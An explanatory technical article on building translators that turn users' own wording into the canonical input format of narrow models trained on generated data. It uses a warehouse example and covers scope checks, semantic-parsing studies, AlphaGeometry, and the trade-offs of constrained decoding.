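# Translating users' own wording into the input format of a model trained on generated data

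## The generator's format and the sentences people write

A specialist is a narrow machine-learning model trained only on examples made up by a computer program. The program, called the generator, builds an input from a set of rules, works out the right answer and stores the pair, often millions of times. Developers choose this method when real examples are scarce or expensive to label. It also appeals to people who worry about models receiving inputs unlike their training data, because the generator's rules define exactly which inputs the training data could have contained, and nobody can define this for a model trained on text from the web.

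The generator produces its inputs in one fixed wording or notation, the canonical form, but people do not write that way. A usable system therefore needs a translator, which turns a user's own words into canonical form before the specialist runs. In *Unnatural Language Processing*, Marzoev, Madden and colleagues (2020) write this as f(x) = f̃(π(x)), where x is what the user typed, π is the translator and f̃ is the specialist. They note that without π, the behaviour of a model trained only on a grammar's sentences is "undetermined" on most inputs. They cite a benchmark of drone instructions on which models trained on synthetic sentences trailed those trained on real users' sentences by over 54% in accuracy.

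AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad geometry, illustrates how far canonical form can be from ordinary writing. Its first version trained on 100 million generated examples and accepted problems only in a small formal language with nine basic predicates. In that language, the goal of proving that a triangle's angles at B and C are equal becomes "eqangle b a b c c b c a" (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*). People had to translate problems into this language by hand.

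### An exact test for canonical input

G is the generator's grammar, the rules it uses to build inputs, and L(G) is the set of all strings those rules can produce. A scope check determines whether a string s belongs to L(G), without using a learned component or a threshold.

An invented warehouse system will serve as the running example. Its generator produces sentences of a single pattern, "move [1-100] [item] from [bay] to [bay]", with 20 items and 8 bays, and the two bays always differ. That makes 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs of bays, so

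|L(G)| = 20 × 100 × 56 = 112,000.

The generator's language has only 112,000 sentences, such as "move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3", so the scope check can look up a sentence in a table of all of them.

Larger grammars need a procedure instead of a table to check whether a string belongs to the language. For a regular language, the simplest class, a finite-state machine can do this by reading the string once from left to right. Context-free grammars, which allow phrases to nest to any depth, require more computation, but standard parsing algorithms can check a string in time that grows at most with the cube of its length. Both procedures always stop and give the correct answer for every possible string, including those the system's builders didn't anticipate.

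The precedent comes from computer security, where Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011) that programmers should treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language and check each input with a recognizer for that language before doing anything else with it. They also warned that membership in a sufficiently expressive language is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every string whether it belongs to the language. A generator written as an unrestricted program could define such a language. The warehouse generator does not, and neither do the question grammars discussed below, which stop at a maximum depth and so produce finite sets.

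Hand-written recognizers are a more common danger, because they often accept more than the specification allows. Suppose an engineer codes the warehouse pattern and forgets that the bays must differ. The check then accepts 20 × 100 × 64 = 128,000 strings, including 16,000 that the generator never produces, such as "move 5 red crates from bay 2 to bay 2". Comparing the two grammars can't always catch such a mistake. Sassaman and colleagues point out that whether two grammars define the same language is undecidable beyond the regular and deterministic context-free classes. It is safer to derive the check from the generator's rules than to write those rules a second time.

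Membership in L(G) can be checked exactly, but it means only that the generator could have produced the string. The specialist may still answer incorrectly, especially where training sampled only a small part of L(G), and the string may not be what the user meant.

### Three messages from the warehouse floor

Three workers type the following:

- "please take 12 red crates out of bay 1 and put them in bay 3"
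- "shift a dozen red crates from bay 1 over to bay 3 unless the forklift is out"
- "who is on the night shift tomorrow?"

The bare scope check rejects all three because none of them is among the 112,000 sentences. It would also reject "Move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3" because of the capital M, and "move 1 red crate from bay 1 to bay 3" because the generator has no rule for singulars and produces "move 1 red crates". The check keeps all unfamiliar sentences from reaching the specialist, but it also blocks almost everything else.

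The request to take 12 red crates out of bay 1 is an in-scope paraphrase because a canonical sentence expresses exactly what the worker wants, so refusing it is a mistake. No canonical sentence expresses the meaning of the question about the night shift, which makes it an out-of-scope request that is right to refuse.

The forklift message is harder. Most of it can be put into canonical wording, with "move" for "shift" and "12" for "a dozen". But no sentence in L(G) can express a condition, so the request as a whole is out of scope. If a translator drops the condition, it produces "move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3", which passes the scope check, and the crates move whether or not the forklift is out.

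### Other words and other meanings

Work on semantic parsing, the task of turning sentences into formal expressions that a computer can execute, separates the two difficulties in the forklift message. Herzig and Berant (2019), in *Don't paraphrase, detect!*, start from the probability p(x, z) that a user utters sentence x with meaning z, and factor it as

p(x, z) = p(z) p(x | z).

Generated data can differ from real data in p(x | z), how people word a given meaning, or in p(z), which meanings they want to express. In *On The Ingredients of an Effective Zero-shot Semantic Parser*, Yin, Wieting and colleagues (2021) call the first difference the language gap and the second the logical gap. "A dozen" is an example of the language gap, and "unless the forklift is out" is an example of the logical gap.

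Herzig and Berant measured the language gap using two sets of questions, one about US geography and one about academic papers. Twelve graduate students reworded canonical sentences whose meanings matched those of the real questions, so that only the wording differed from what users had written. On geography, a parser trained on the students' sentences reached 77.7% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for one trained on the real questions. On academic papers, the figures were 73.5% and 83.4%. The students had instructions to depart from the original wording, and most crowd workers would probably do worse. People who reword a stilted sentence tend to stay close to it, so they do not turn "river that traverses california and that has the largest length" into "What is the longest river in California?"

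The logical gap reduced accuracy more. A parser trained on reworded output of the grammar answered 78.73% of the geography questions correctly when the grammar had produced their logical structure, and 10.71% when it had not. For academic papers, accuracy fell from 65.58% to 5.24%. Questions with unusual structures may be harder anyway, so the missing training examples may not explain the whole difference. With a larger and more varied set of generated examples, Yin and colleagues later reached about 50% on academic papers and 38% on geography for structures outside the generated data, compared with 82% on both for structures inside it. That is a real advance in generalization, but a warehouse system that got half its unfamiliar orders wrong would still be unreliable.

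Developers can narrow the logical gap by enlarging the grammar. When Herzig and Berant raised their grammar's maximum depth from 5 to 7, the share of real geography questions whose structure it contained rose from 76.52% to 94.13%, but the number of generated sentences rose from 4,480 to over two million. Many such sentences are useless. Even at depth 5, Herzig and Berant judged 31 of 100 sampled geography sentences unlikely to come from any real user.

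Chervonyi and colleagues added predicates to AlphaGeometry's input language, raising the share of International Mathematical Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 that it can express from 66% to 88%. The remaining 12% involve three-dimensional geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or an arbitrary number of points, and rewording them would not make them expressible. The team also asked Google's Gemini model to translate the 44 problems that the language could express, and it translated 33. The 11 it failed to translate make up 22% of all the problems, compared with the 12% that the language cannot express.

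Language models have improved since, but the language gap has not closed. Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NL2AGBench*, tested ten models on translating 48 English problems into AlphaGeometry's language. All 48 already had a verified formal version, so the logical gap did not affect the results. The best closed models scored at least 85%. The problems differ from those in the earlier test, so the two scores do not show a trend. The newer test also counts a translation as successful if AlphaGeometry runs it without error, even if it states a different problem from the English one.

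Real traffic can look even less like generated data than these experiments suggest. Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, had six large language models write 118,098 search queries for a British used-car site from structured search settings, then compared them with 15,304 queries that users had typed. The generated queries averaged 17.6 words and the real ones 4.8. Queries of two words or fewer made up 47.3% of the real set and 0.9% of the generated set. A short message can leave out something that canonical form requires. A worker who types "red crates to bay 3" has given neither a number nor a starting bay. With 100 possible numbers and 7 possible starting bays, 700 canonical sentences fit that message, and only the worker knows which one is meant.

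Shoppers on the same site also asked for "reliable" and "decent" cars, but none of the 47 search fields can hold those words. Researchers have long called this kind of mismatch the vocabulary problem. A single adjective can also create a logical gap, and it is sometimes hard to tell which gap a phrase falls into. The language models that Ventirozos and colleagues used as judges accepted "low mileage" as a faithful rendering of a 40,000-mile limit, while the exact scoring rule counted it as an error. If a worker writes "a few crates" and the translator settles on 3, the translator has made a decision that the worker did not make, because "a few", unlike "a dozen", does not mean a particular number.

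The translator should close only the language gap. When a user's meaning has no canonical sentence, any translation would be wrong, so the translator should output nothing. Closing the logical gap requires extending the generator and retraining the specialist.

### Counting what goes wrong

A system with a scope check and a translator can fail in opposite directions. In a false acceptance it acts on a canonical sentence that does not mean what the user asked. In a false rejection it refuses a request that canonical form could have expressed. Pushing one down tends to push the other up, and the study of models that may decline to answer has a standard way to describe the exchange. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named it the risk-coverage trade-off. In the form of simple counts, close to the one that Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use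 in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, it needs only three numbers. Let N be the number of requests, A the number on which the system acts, and W the number of those that it handles wrongly. Then

coverage = A / N

risk = W / A.

If the specialist makes no mistakes on canonical input, W is the number of false acceptances. The false rejection rate is the number of false rejections divided by the number of in-scope requests.

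Suppose 100 messages reach the warehouse system in a day, 70 of them in-scope paraphrases and 30 out of scope.

| Requests | Acts on the right sentence | Acts on a wrong sentence | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 in scope | 60 | 2 | 8 |
| 30 out of scope | 0 | 6 | 24 |

The system acts on 68 requests, so coverage is 68%. Eight of those actions are false acceptances, so the risk is 8/68, or about 12%. The 8 refusals in the top row are false rejections, about 11% of the in-scope requests. All 8 wrong sentences are valid canonical sentences, and all pass the scope check.

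Full coverage is the wrong goal here. A system that acted on all 100 messages would have a risk of at least 30%, however good its translations, because 30 of the requests have no right sentence to act on. The bare scope check has zero coverage and makes 70 false rejections. Its risk is undefined because A is zero.

A translator can make fewer errors by answering only when it is confident, but it may then answer far fewer questions. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) studies models that turn questions into database queries, and combines several confidence signals to decide when to answer. With a target risk of 40%, the system answered 58% of the questions and got 38% of those wrong. With a target of 20%, it answered only 9% and got 14% of those wrong.

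The scope check does not help with this choice, because it examines only the translator's output. The user's message goes first to the translator, which is usually a learned component with no exact boundary of its own, so unfamiliar input may enter there unchecked. Designers can guard against this with rejection by default, refusing every request that is not positively shown to be in scope. But a system also has to be habitable, meaning that people can say what they want without straying outside the language it accepts, and refusing by default may make that harder.

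## How the translation is learned

Developers build translators in three main ways. They search for the canonical sentence closest to what the user typed, train a network on reworded canonical sentences, or ask a general language model to write the canonical sentence. In the warehouse, each kind has to turn "please take 12 red crates out of bay 1 and put them in bay 3" into "move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3".

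### Searching for the nearest sentence

The search method, which Marzoev and colleagues call projection, needs no examples of real requests. It relies on an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) so that sentences with similar meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. The translator π embeds the user's sentence x, compares it with the embedding of every sentence s in the generator's language, and picks the closest:

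π(x) = arg min over s in L(G) of δ(embed(x), embed(s)).

"Arg min" means the sentence s for which the distance δ is smallest. Marzoev and colleagues used the cosine distance,

δ(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and grows with the angle between them. Their embeddings were averages of word vectors from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

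The warehouse system would embed its 112,000 canonical sentences once and store the vectors. When the worker's message arrived, the system would embed it, compute its distance to each stored vector and send the nearest sentence to the specialist. A computer can do this quickly for 112,000 sentences, but a larger grammar may generate too many to list or compare.

One shortcut is hashing. The system draws random planes through the origin and records one bit per plane for which side a vector lies on. Two vectors separated by an angle θ fall on the same side of a random plane with probability 1 − θ/180°, so similar sentences tend to get the same string of bits. The search can then skip sentences whose bits differ, but it can also skip the right one. With eight planes and an angle of 18°, two sentences get identical bits with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Using fewer planes, or also searching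 sentences whose bits differ slightly, makes a miss less likely but requires more comparisons.

For large grammars, Marzoev and colleagues build the canonical sentence from the top of the grammar down. Suppose the warehouse generator had a second pattern, "count [item] in [bay]". The search would then go like this:

1. Embed both patterns with blanks in their slots, and keep the one closer to the worker's message, here "move … … from … to …".
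2. Try all 100 numbers in the first blank, and keep the one that brings the unfinished sentence closest to the message.
3. Do the same with the 20 items, the 8 starting bays and the 7 remaining destinations.

This takes 2 + 100 + 20 + 8 + 7 = 137 comparisons instead of more than 112,000. BERT can embed the unfinished sentences because its training consisted largely of filling in blanks. However, if the search mistakenly picks "count" early on, it can't go back to "move" later. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several of the best partial sentences at each step.

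A vector for a whole sentence also blurs its details. Marzoev and colleagues found that their embeddings did not always separate "go through the yellow door and pick up the red ball" from the same sentence with the colours swapped. They therefore added a term that compares noun phrases. Software extracts the noun phrases from the user's sentence and from the candidate, pairs them so that the total distance is as small as possible, and adds that total to the score:

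δ′(x, s) = δ(embed(x), embed(s)) + α Σ δ(embed(p), embed(q)).

The sum runs over the pairs, with p from the user's sentence and q from the candidate, and α sets the term's weight. In the warehouse, the term penalizes "move 12 blue crates from bay 1 to bay 3", because "12 blue crates" matches poorly with "12 red crates". But it can't rule out "move 12 red crates from bay 3 to bay 1", which has exactly the same noun phrases as the correct sentence, so only the coarse whole-sentence distance can distinguish the two. A large α also causes errors. Marzoev and colleagues warn that it could match the instruction about the yellow door and the red ball to "put the red ball next to the yellow door", which mentions the same things but asks for something else.

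Projection uses an arg min, so it always returns a sentence, even when the request is out of scope. For the question about tomorrow's night shift, it would send the specialist the nearest of the 112,000 sentences, and the scope check would accept that sentence because it belongs to L(G). The hierarchical search could end up with no candidates, because it discards any pattern that calls for a different number of noun phrases than the user's sentence contains. But this rule is a poor test of scope, because it can also discard the right answer. If the software counts "them" as a noun phrase, the request to take 12 red crates out of bay 1 and put them in bay 3 has four, while the canonical pattern has three.

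Marzoev and colleagues tested projection on Overnight, a benchmark with eight sets of questions on subjects such as basketball, recipes and restaurants. They measured how often each system produced exactly the right formal expression.

| Training data | System | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated sentences | Plain network | 0.19 |
| Generated sentences | Network with BERT | 0.35 |
| Generated sentences | Projection | 0.37 |
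| Human-written sentences | Plain network | 0.27 |
| Human-written sentences | Network with BERT | 0.42 |

The system with projection was almost twice as accurate as a plain network trained on the same generated data. It led a network that used BERT's word vectors by only two points, and that network did better on two of the eight sets. Crowd workers had written the test questions by rewording canonical sentences, so every question was in scope, yet the system with projection still got 63% of them wrong. That would be far too many errors for a warehouse, even though the measure counts equivalent expressions as errors and some of the errors came from the network behind the translator.

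The other test used BabyAI, a simulated world in which an agent carries out instructions from an artificial language of about 40,000 sentences. Crowd workers watched videos of the agent and wrote their own instructions without seeing the canonical ones. With projection and the noun-phrase term, the agent succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 59% without the term and 56% when the network read the workers' instructions directly. Without projection, further training on 2,048 human-written examples raised the success rate only to 59%. Some instructions were impossible to translate from the text alone. One worker wrote "the top door" where the canonical instruction had "a gray door", and a translator would have to see the scene to know these were the same door.

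These results date from 2020. A newer embedding model would probably find the right sentence more often, but the arg min would still return a sentence for every message.

### Training on reworded sentences

The Overnight benchmark takes its name from a procedure that Wang, Berant and Liang introduced in 2015 for building a semantic parser without any existing data. Adapted to the warehouse, it has three steps:

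1. The generator produces canonical sentences, such as "move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3".
2. Crowd workers reword each one, for example as "take 12 red crates from bay 1 and put them in bay 3".
3. Developers train a network to turn the workers' sentences back into the canonical ones.

A program can put other numbers, items and bays into the same reworded sentence, so nobody has to pay for 112,000 rewordings. Campagna, Xu and colleagues (2019) used this technique in *Genie* for a virtual assistant that can, for instance, post a picture or send a message when a file changes. Their toolkit, also called Genie, combined 24,451 crowd-written rewordings with 1.7 million generated sentences and expanded them into 3.6 million training examples.

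A network of this kind writes its output piece by piece, so unlike projection it can produce a string that is not canonical. The scope check would stop such a string, but most errors are well-formed strings that mistranslate the input. Genie produced a well-formed program for 96% of 1,480 validation commands and the right program for 68%. A format check could therefore have caught errors on only 4% of the commands, while on 28% the program was well formed but wrong.

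Developers often test such translators on rewordings that they held back from training. The translators score much higher on these rewordings than on sentences that people wrote without seeing a canonical sentence.

| Translator | Held-back rewordings | Real or realistic requests |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight method, US geography | over 80% | 61.9% |
| Overnight method, academic papers | over 80% | 40.8% |
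| Virtual assistant before Genie | 95% | about 40% |
| Virtual assistant with Genie | 87% | 62–63% |

The first two rows come from Herzig and Berant and the last two from Campagna and colleagues. Genie scored 87% on the harder of the two assistant tests, in which commands combined functions in ways that the training data did not contain. The older assistant's accuracy fell from 95% to 48% on a test of that kind.

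To collect realistic commands, Campagna and colleagues showed crowd workers a list of things the assistant could do, took the list away, and asked them for commands they would find useful. The researchers kept only the commands the assistant could carry out. The 62% accuracy therefore applies only to requests the assistant can handle, and real users would also send requests it can't.

Testing on held-back rewordings overstates accuracy because they come from the same source as the training data. If x is the wording and z is the meaning, neither factor of p(x, z) = p(z) p(x | z) changes between training and testing. The mix of meanings, p(z), is the same because the generator chose them all, and the wording given the meaning, p(x | z), is similar because the same kind of worker rewrote the same kind of stilted sentence. Real users ask for different things. For example, Herzig and Berant found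 negation, as in "state with no rivers", in 55% of the generated geography examples and 1% of the real ones.

Parsers score higher on sentence structures that were repeated in training, even when people wrote all the requests. Tran and Tan (2020), in *Generating Synthetic Data for Task-Oriented Semantic Parsing with Hierarchical Representations*, trained a parser on navigation requests such as questions about traffic. It parsed 89% of test sentences correctly when their structure occurred at least five times in training, and 62% when it never occurred. A test set made up mostly of familiar structures therefore includes few of the cases where the translator is weakest.

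Testing on rewordings can even favour a translator that does worse on realistic commands. Campagna and colleagues trained one version of their network only on crowd-written rewordings and another only on generated sentences. The version trained on rewordings scored higher on held-back rewordings (82% against 48%) but lower on the realistic commands from crowd workers (46% against 53%). Training on both kinds of data worked best on every test.

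Herzig and Berant instead started from questions users had really asked. For each question, a program found the five most similar canonical sentences, and a crowd worker picked the one with the same meaning, or none. This raised accuracy from 61.9% to 72.0% on geography and from 40.8% to 69.2% on academic papers. It cost $155, compared with $515 for collecting rewordings. The method requires real requests, which a new system lacks, but a prototype can collect them. For example, a warehouse could log what its workers type for a few weeks, even if the first version rejects most of it.

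#### Letting a model do the rewording

Yin and colleagues replaced the crowd workers with a language model. Their system used a grammar to generate questions, kept the ones that another language model rated most natural, and used the BART model to reword them. A parser trained in an earlier round then discarded rewordings that it could not map back to the original meaning. The system ran this cycle twice. Without any human-labelled examples, the final parser correctly answered 75.5% of real questions about academic papers and 74.1% of those about geography. The same parser reached 79.7% and 81.9% when trained on real labelled questions.

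Much of the gain came from a few hand-written rules. Yin and colleagues added common phrases to the grammar, such as "most recent" for "that has the largest publication year". In their tests on academic papers, accuracy rose from 66.3% with the basic grammar to 77.8% with the added rules. A warehouse developer could do the same with "a dozen" and "shift". The developer would add these phrases to the grammar that produces the translator's training data. The specialist's own grammar could stay as it is, so the scope check would not change.

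Automatic rewording also introduces errors. Yin and colleagues estimated that BART preserved the meaning about 70% of the time when rewording plausible questions and 30% of the time when rewording implausible ones. Their filter let some wrong rewordings through and, in its first round, rejected about 40% of the correct ones. In the warehouse, a model might reword "move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3" as "bring the red crates to bay 3". Training on that pair would teach the translator to invent a number and a starting bay, and an order with those invented details would pass the scope check.

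Newer language models still make such mistakes. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), one language model reworded instructions for simulated robots, and a second model approved the results as equivalent. One of the authors checked 240 of the approved rewordings and found that 78 changed the task.

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues tested a specialist without a translator. The model, OpenVLA, controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, and its developers had trained it on just ten instructions with one fixed wording each. It succeeded 85.6% of the time with the original wording and 47.6% with a reworded instruction. Giving it three rewordings at once and choosing the most typical of its three responses gave a success rate of 53.2%, which is not clearly better than a single rewording. Choosing the wording in which the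 model was most confident gave 57.6%. When the original instruction was one of four options, the model was most confident in it only 37% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Training on reworded instructions solved the problem in these tests. Phrasings withheld from training then raised the success rate by 2 points, whereas they lowered it by 32 points for a model given the same amount of extra training on the original wording. A language model wrote the withheld phrasings too, so people's own instructions might be harder.

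Li and colleagues trained the robot model itself on the rewordings, so it needs no separate translator. This would be a mistake for a specialist guarded by a scope check. No grammar defines the set of rewordings that a language model might write, so the developers would lose their exact test of what the specialist's training could have contained. They can keep that test by training only the translator on rewordings.

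### Asking a language model to write canonical form

A language model can also translate without special training. The developer writes a prompt that describes the canonical pattern, gives examples of users' messages with their translations, and ends with the new message. The model then writes the canonical sentence. Shin and colleagues used GPT-3 this way in 2021, with constrained decoding to keep its output inside the grammar.

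Many developers now ask for a function call instead, which names an operation and its arguments:

`move(count=12, item="red crates", from=1, to=3)`

A few lines of ordinary code can turn this into "move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3". The code introduces no errors, so any mistake in meaning must come from the language model.

How well this works depends heavily on the model and on how difficult the format is. In their AlphaGeometry test, Xiao and colleagues gave models the language's definitions and hand-written rules, first without examples and then with 54 translated problems.

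| Model | Without examples | With 54 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 62.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 12.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0% | 23% |
| Three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters | 0% | 0% |

Scores of 85% and above required a person to supply a diagram of the problem and, if the translation still failed, point out the specific error. This help is useful for diagnosis, but translation is not automated if an expert has to correct it.

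Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) did little for the small models. They learned to imitate the notation but often described the wrong geometric figure. Xiao and colleagues conclude that small models lack both familiarity with the language and the reasoning the task requires. Stronger general models have appeared since the test, so a developer could probably beat its top scores today.

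A small model can do well when the format is easier. *GLARE* (2026) describes an interface for questions about how a machine-learning system behaves. It translates the questions with Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter open model from Google, fine-tuned to write database queries. When the test questions contained spelling errors, the model produced the right query 79.6% of the time, compared with 48.7% for a set of hand-written text patterns. Replacing words with synonyms did not reduce the model's accuracy, and it was 17 percentage points more accurate than the patterns on those questions. It also gave identical queries for differently worded versions of a question in 744 of 791 tests, though those queries could still be wrong.

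When a user chose a word missing from the hand-written patterns, the software silently moved on to a different pattern and produced the wrong query, which was a more serious fault than the patterns' low accuracy. A translator with no learned component can therefore also cause false acceptances, unless its developers make it refuse any input its patterns do not fully match.

A warehouse order is more like these database questions than like olympiad geometry. It has one verb and four slots, and most messages directly state what goes in the slots. A small model trained to write function calls might handle most of these messages. Writing AlphaGeometry's language is harder because the model has to work out how to construct a diagram.

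#### The choice of notation

Developers can also make translation easier by changing the notation. In *Intermediate Languages Matter*, Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025) had seven language models of 8 to 671 billion parameters translate logic puzzles into four formal languages. A conventional solver then worked out the answers. Averaged over the models and two sets of puzzles, the share of correct answers ranged from 46% for Pyke, a rule-based language, to 65% for standard first-order logic.

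Two of the four options, called FOL and NLTK, expressed the same logic in different symbols. Beiser and colleagues wrote a parser that converts FOL into NLTK's notation, so the same solver handled both. The overall difference between them was five points, but one 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 33% with FOL and 16% with NLTK. The ranking varied between models, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. The scores also overstate how accurate the translations were, because a wrong translation can still give the right answer to a yes-or-no puzzle by luck.

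The translator can write whatever form it handles best, and an exact program can then convert the result into the specialist's own notation. This helps only with the language gap. A developer could compare several forms on a few hundred real messages before choosing one.

### Who translated for AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry is a good test of automatic translation because its developers published results both for translating problems and for solving them. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the first version, which relied on translation by hand, on geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad since 2000. The system's language could represent 75% of these problems, excluding combinatorial ones, which left 30 for the test. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30, but this widely quoted score covers only problems that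 a person had already confirmed to be in scope and translated correctly.

For AlphaGeometry 2, Chervonyi and colleagues automated part of this work with Google's Gemini model. They translated several dozen problems by hand and used them as examples in a prompt. They then had Gemini translate each new problem five times and, in a sixth request, combine the five attempts into one answer. Gemini made almost no mistakes on easier problems.

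The translator, Gemini, was the weaker part of the system. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 olympiad problems (84%), failing on only 2 of the 44 that its language could express, whereas Gemini failed to translate 11 of those 44. If users had typed the problems in English, most of the failures would have occurred before AlphaGeometry 2 started.

Chervonyi and colleagues explain that the task is harder than translating between human languages because the translator often has to reformulate a problem before the formal language can express it, and may have to settle an ambiguity that a human reader would hardly notice. The translator therefore does some of the mathematical work that the specialist would otherwise do.

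Google DeepMind also relied on people for AlphaProof, its system for proving theorems in the formal language Lean. At the 2024 olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand as soon as the organizers released them, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. This made sense for a competition with six problems and expert staff, but a warehouse with hundreds of messages a day could not work this way.

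### A small translator or a general one

A small translator suits a narrow system because its developers can inspect every training example, run it on their own computers and keep it unchanged for years. But much of users' wording will be new to it, which can lower its accuracy. Genie's accuracy fell from 87% on rewordings to 62% on realistic commands, and the small models in Xiao and colleagues' test could not write AlphaGeometry's language at all.

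A general language model has been trained on far more of the ways people express themselves, including slang, misspellings and other languages. But using one to translate for the specialist model brings back the kind of model the narrow system was meant to replace, one whose training inputs nobody can define exactly. If a company rents the model from a supplier, an update may also change translations that used to be correct.

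The scope check limits the damage a general model can do when it translates requests for the warehouse specialist. Whatever the general model writes, only one of 112,000 canonical sentences can reach the specialist, so each message carries at most 17 bits of information (log₂(112,000) ≈ 17). The general model can't give the specialist a strange input or make it do anything except move crates between bays, which is safer than letting a general model control the warehouse directly. The check doesn't ensure that the right crates move, and it offers less protection where some canonical sentences are dangerous in themselves, such as orders to delete records or pay invoices.

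A small translator is also not as narrow as its size suggests. Projection depends on BERT, Yin and colleagues' parser starts from BERT, and the translator in *GLARE* starts from Gemma. Both BERT and Gemma had already been trained on large amounts of general text. In the Overnight test, the plain network scored 0.35 with such pretraining and 0.19 without it. The developers of a small translator know which examples they added, but they can't list everything in the earlier training data. Even a complete list would not provide an exact test for users' messages, because no grammar generates every way of asking for 12 red crates.

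Developers can combine the two by using a general model only during development. The general model writes varied rewordings, people check them, and a small translator learns from the checked set. The general model then never sees a live message, and people can find its mistakes in the saved rewordings before any crates are moved incorrectly. This check is essential because about a third of the approved rewordings that Li and colleagues examined had changed the task.

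This combination is probably the better choice for the warehouse, especially once the developers can add real messages from the floor to the training data. The format is simple enough for a small model, and the set of likely requests is limited. For AlphaGeometry's language, the results so far favour a large general model, because translating an olympiad problem requires knowing a good deal of geometry.

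## What forcing the output into the format guarantees

The scope check rejects any string from the translator that is not canonical, even if the only fault is a stray full stop. Constrained decoding prevents such failures by blocking, at each step, every token (usually a word or part of one) that cannot lead to a canonical sentence. This method is reliable, but because every output then passes the scope check, the check is useless as a test of what the user asked.

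### Masking one token at a time

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats. Constrained decoding adds a parser, which keeps track of where the text stands in the grammar:

1. The parser works out which tokens are legal. A token is legal if some canonical sentence begins with the text so far followed by that token.
2. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero, which engineers call masking.
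3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks a token, adds it to the text and returns to step 1.

Generation stops when the decoder picks a special end token. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) defines this token as legal only when the text so far is a complete sentence of the grammar.

Let p(t | x, w) be the probability that the model gives token t after the user's message x and the text so far w, and let A(w) be the set of legal tokens. The new probability of a legal token is

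q(t | x, w) = p(t | x, w) / α(w), where α(w) = Σ p(t | x, w) over all t in A(w).

The quantity α is the share of the model's probability on legal tokens before masking. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call it the feasible mass in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, though "legal mass" is a plainer name.

In the warehouse example, suppose the translator has written "move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay". The legal tokens are now the numbers 2 to 8, because the two bays must differ. If the translator assigns a probability of 0.90 to "3", 0.06 to "three" and 0.04 to "2", masking removes "three" and leaves a total probability of 0.94, so the probability of "3" rises to 0.90/0.94, or about 0.96. Masking prevents the translator from writing a spelling that the scope check would refuse, without changing the meaning.

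Some earlier systems enforced a grammar by giving the model a special vocabulary or architecture. *PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) enforced one on an ordinary pretrained model that turned questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. At each step, PICARD checked the model's few most probable tokens and gave a score of minus infinity to any that its parser rejected. It also checked names against the database. For a question about people's cell phones, one model wrote the nonexistent column name "cell_phone". PICARD blocks that name, so the model can use the real one, "cell_number".

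Scholak and colleagues tested PICARD on Spider, a benchmark of questions about many different databases. Subtracting their figures gives the middle row of this table.

| Outcome with the largest model | Without PICARD | With PICARD |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 74.4% | 79.3% |
| Wrong answer from a query that runs | about 14% | about 19% |
| No usable query | 12% | 2% |

PICARD cut detectable failures by ten percentage points, to 2%. On balance, about half of the failures it removed became right answers and the other half wrong answers that nothing marks as wrong. In the remaining 2%, the search ended without finding a valid query, so the system could still detect the failure.

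Constrained decoding is now a standard feature of model-serving programs. The widely used SGLang and vLLM both include XGrammar, a masking engine, according to *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that masking raised the share of valid output from five small models to 100%, from between 79% and 93%. In those tests, XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare each format and slowed most of the models by less than 4%. Masking did not fix failures to follow the instruction. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this result "wrong answer, valid schema", where a schema is a description of the required format.

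### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking can also make a translator choose a worse sentence than the one its own probabilities favour. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a grammar that accepts 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000, and the 16 strings that start with 1. Suppose a model considers all 32 possible strings equally likely. Discarding the 15 invalid strings and rescaling the rest would give each valid string a probability of 1/17. But with masking, both digits are legal at the first step, so the decoder picks 0 half the time. After that only zeros are legal, so 00000 comes up with probability 1/2.

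The effect also appears with a real model. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, Mixtral, an open language model, produced one about 90% of the time when it wrote freely and 30% of the time with masking to this grammar.

The mask only takes into account whether a valid ending exists, and ignores how probable one is. Park and colleagues define the missing quantity, which they call expected future grammaticality. It is the probability c(w) that the model, continuing freely from the text w, would finish with a valid string. The correct probability of the next token t is proportional to

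p(t | x, w) × c(wt),

where wt is the text with t added. Masking in effect replaces every c above zero with 1. In the example, c is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1, which gives the correct split of 1/17 to 16/17.

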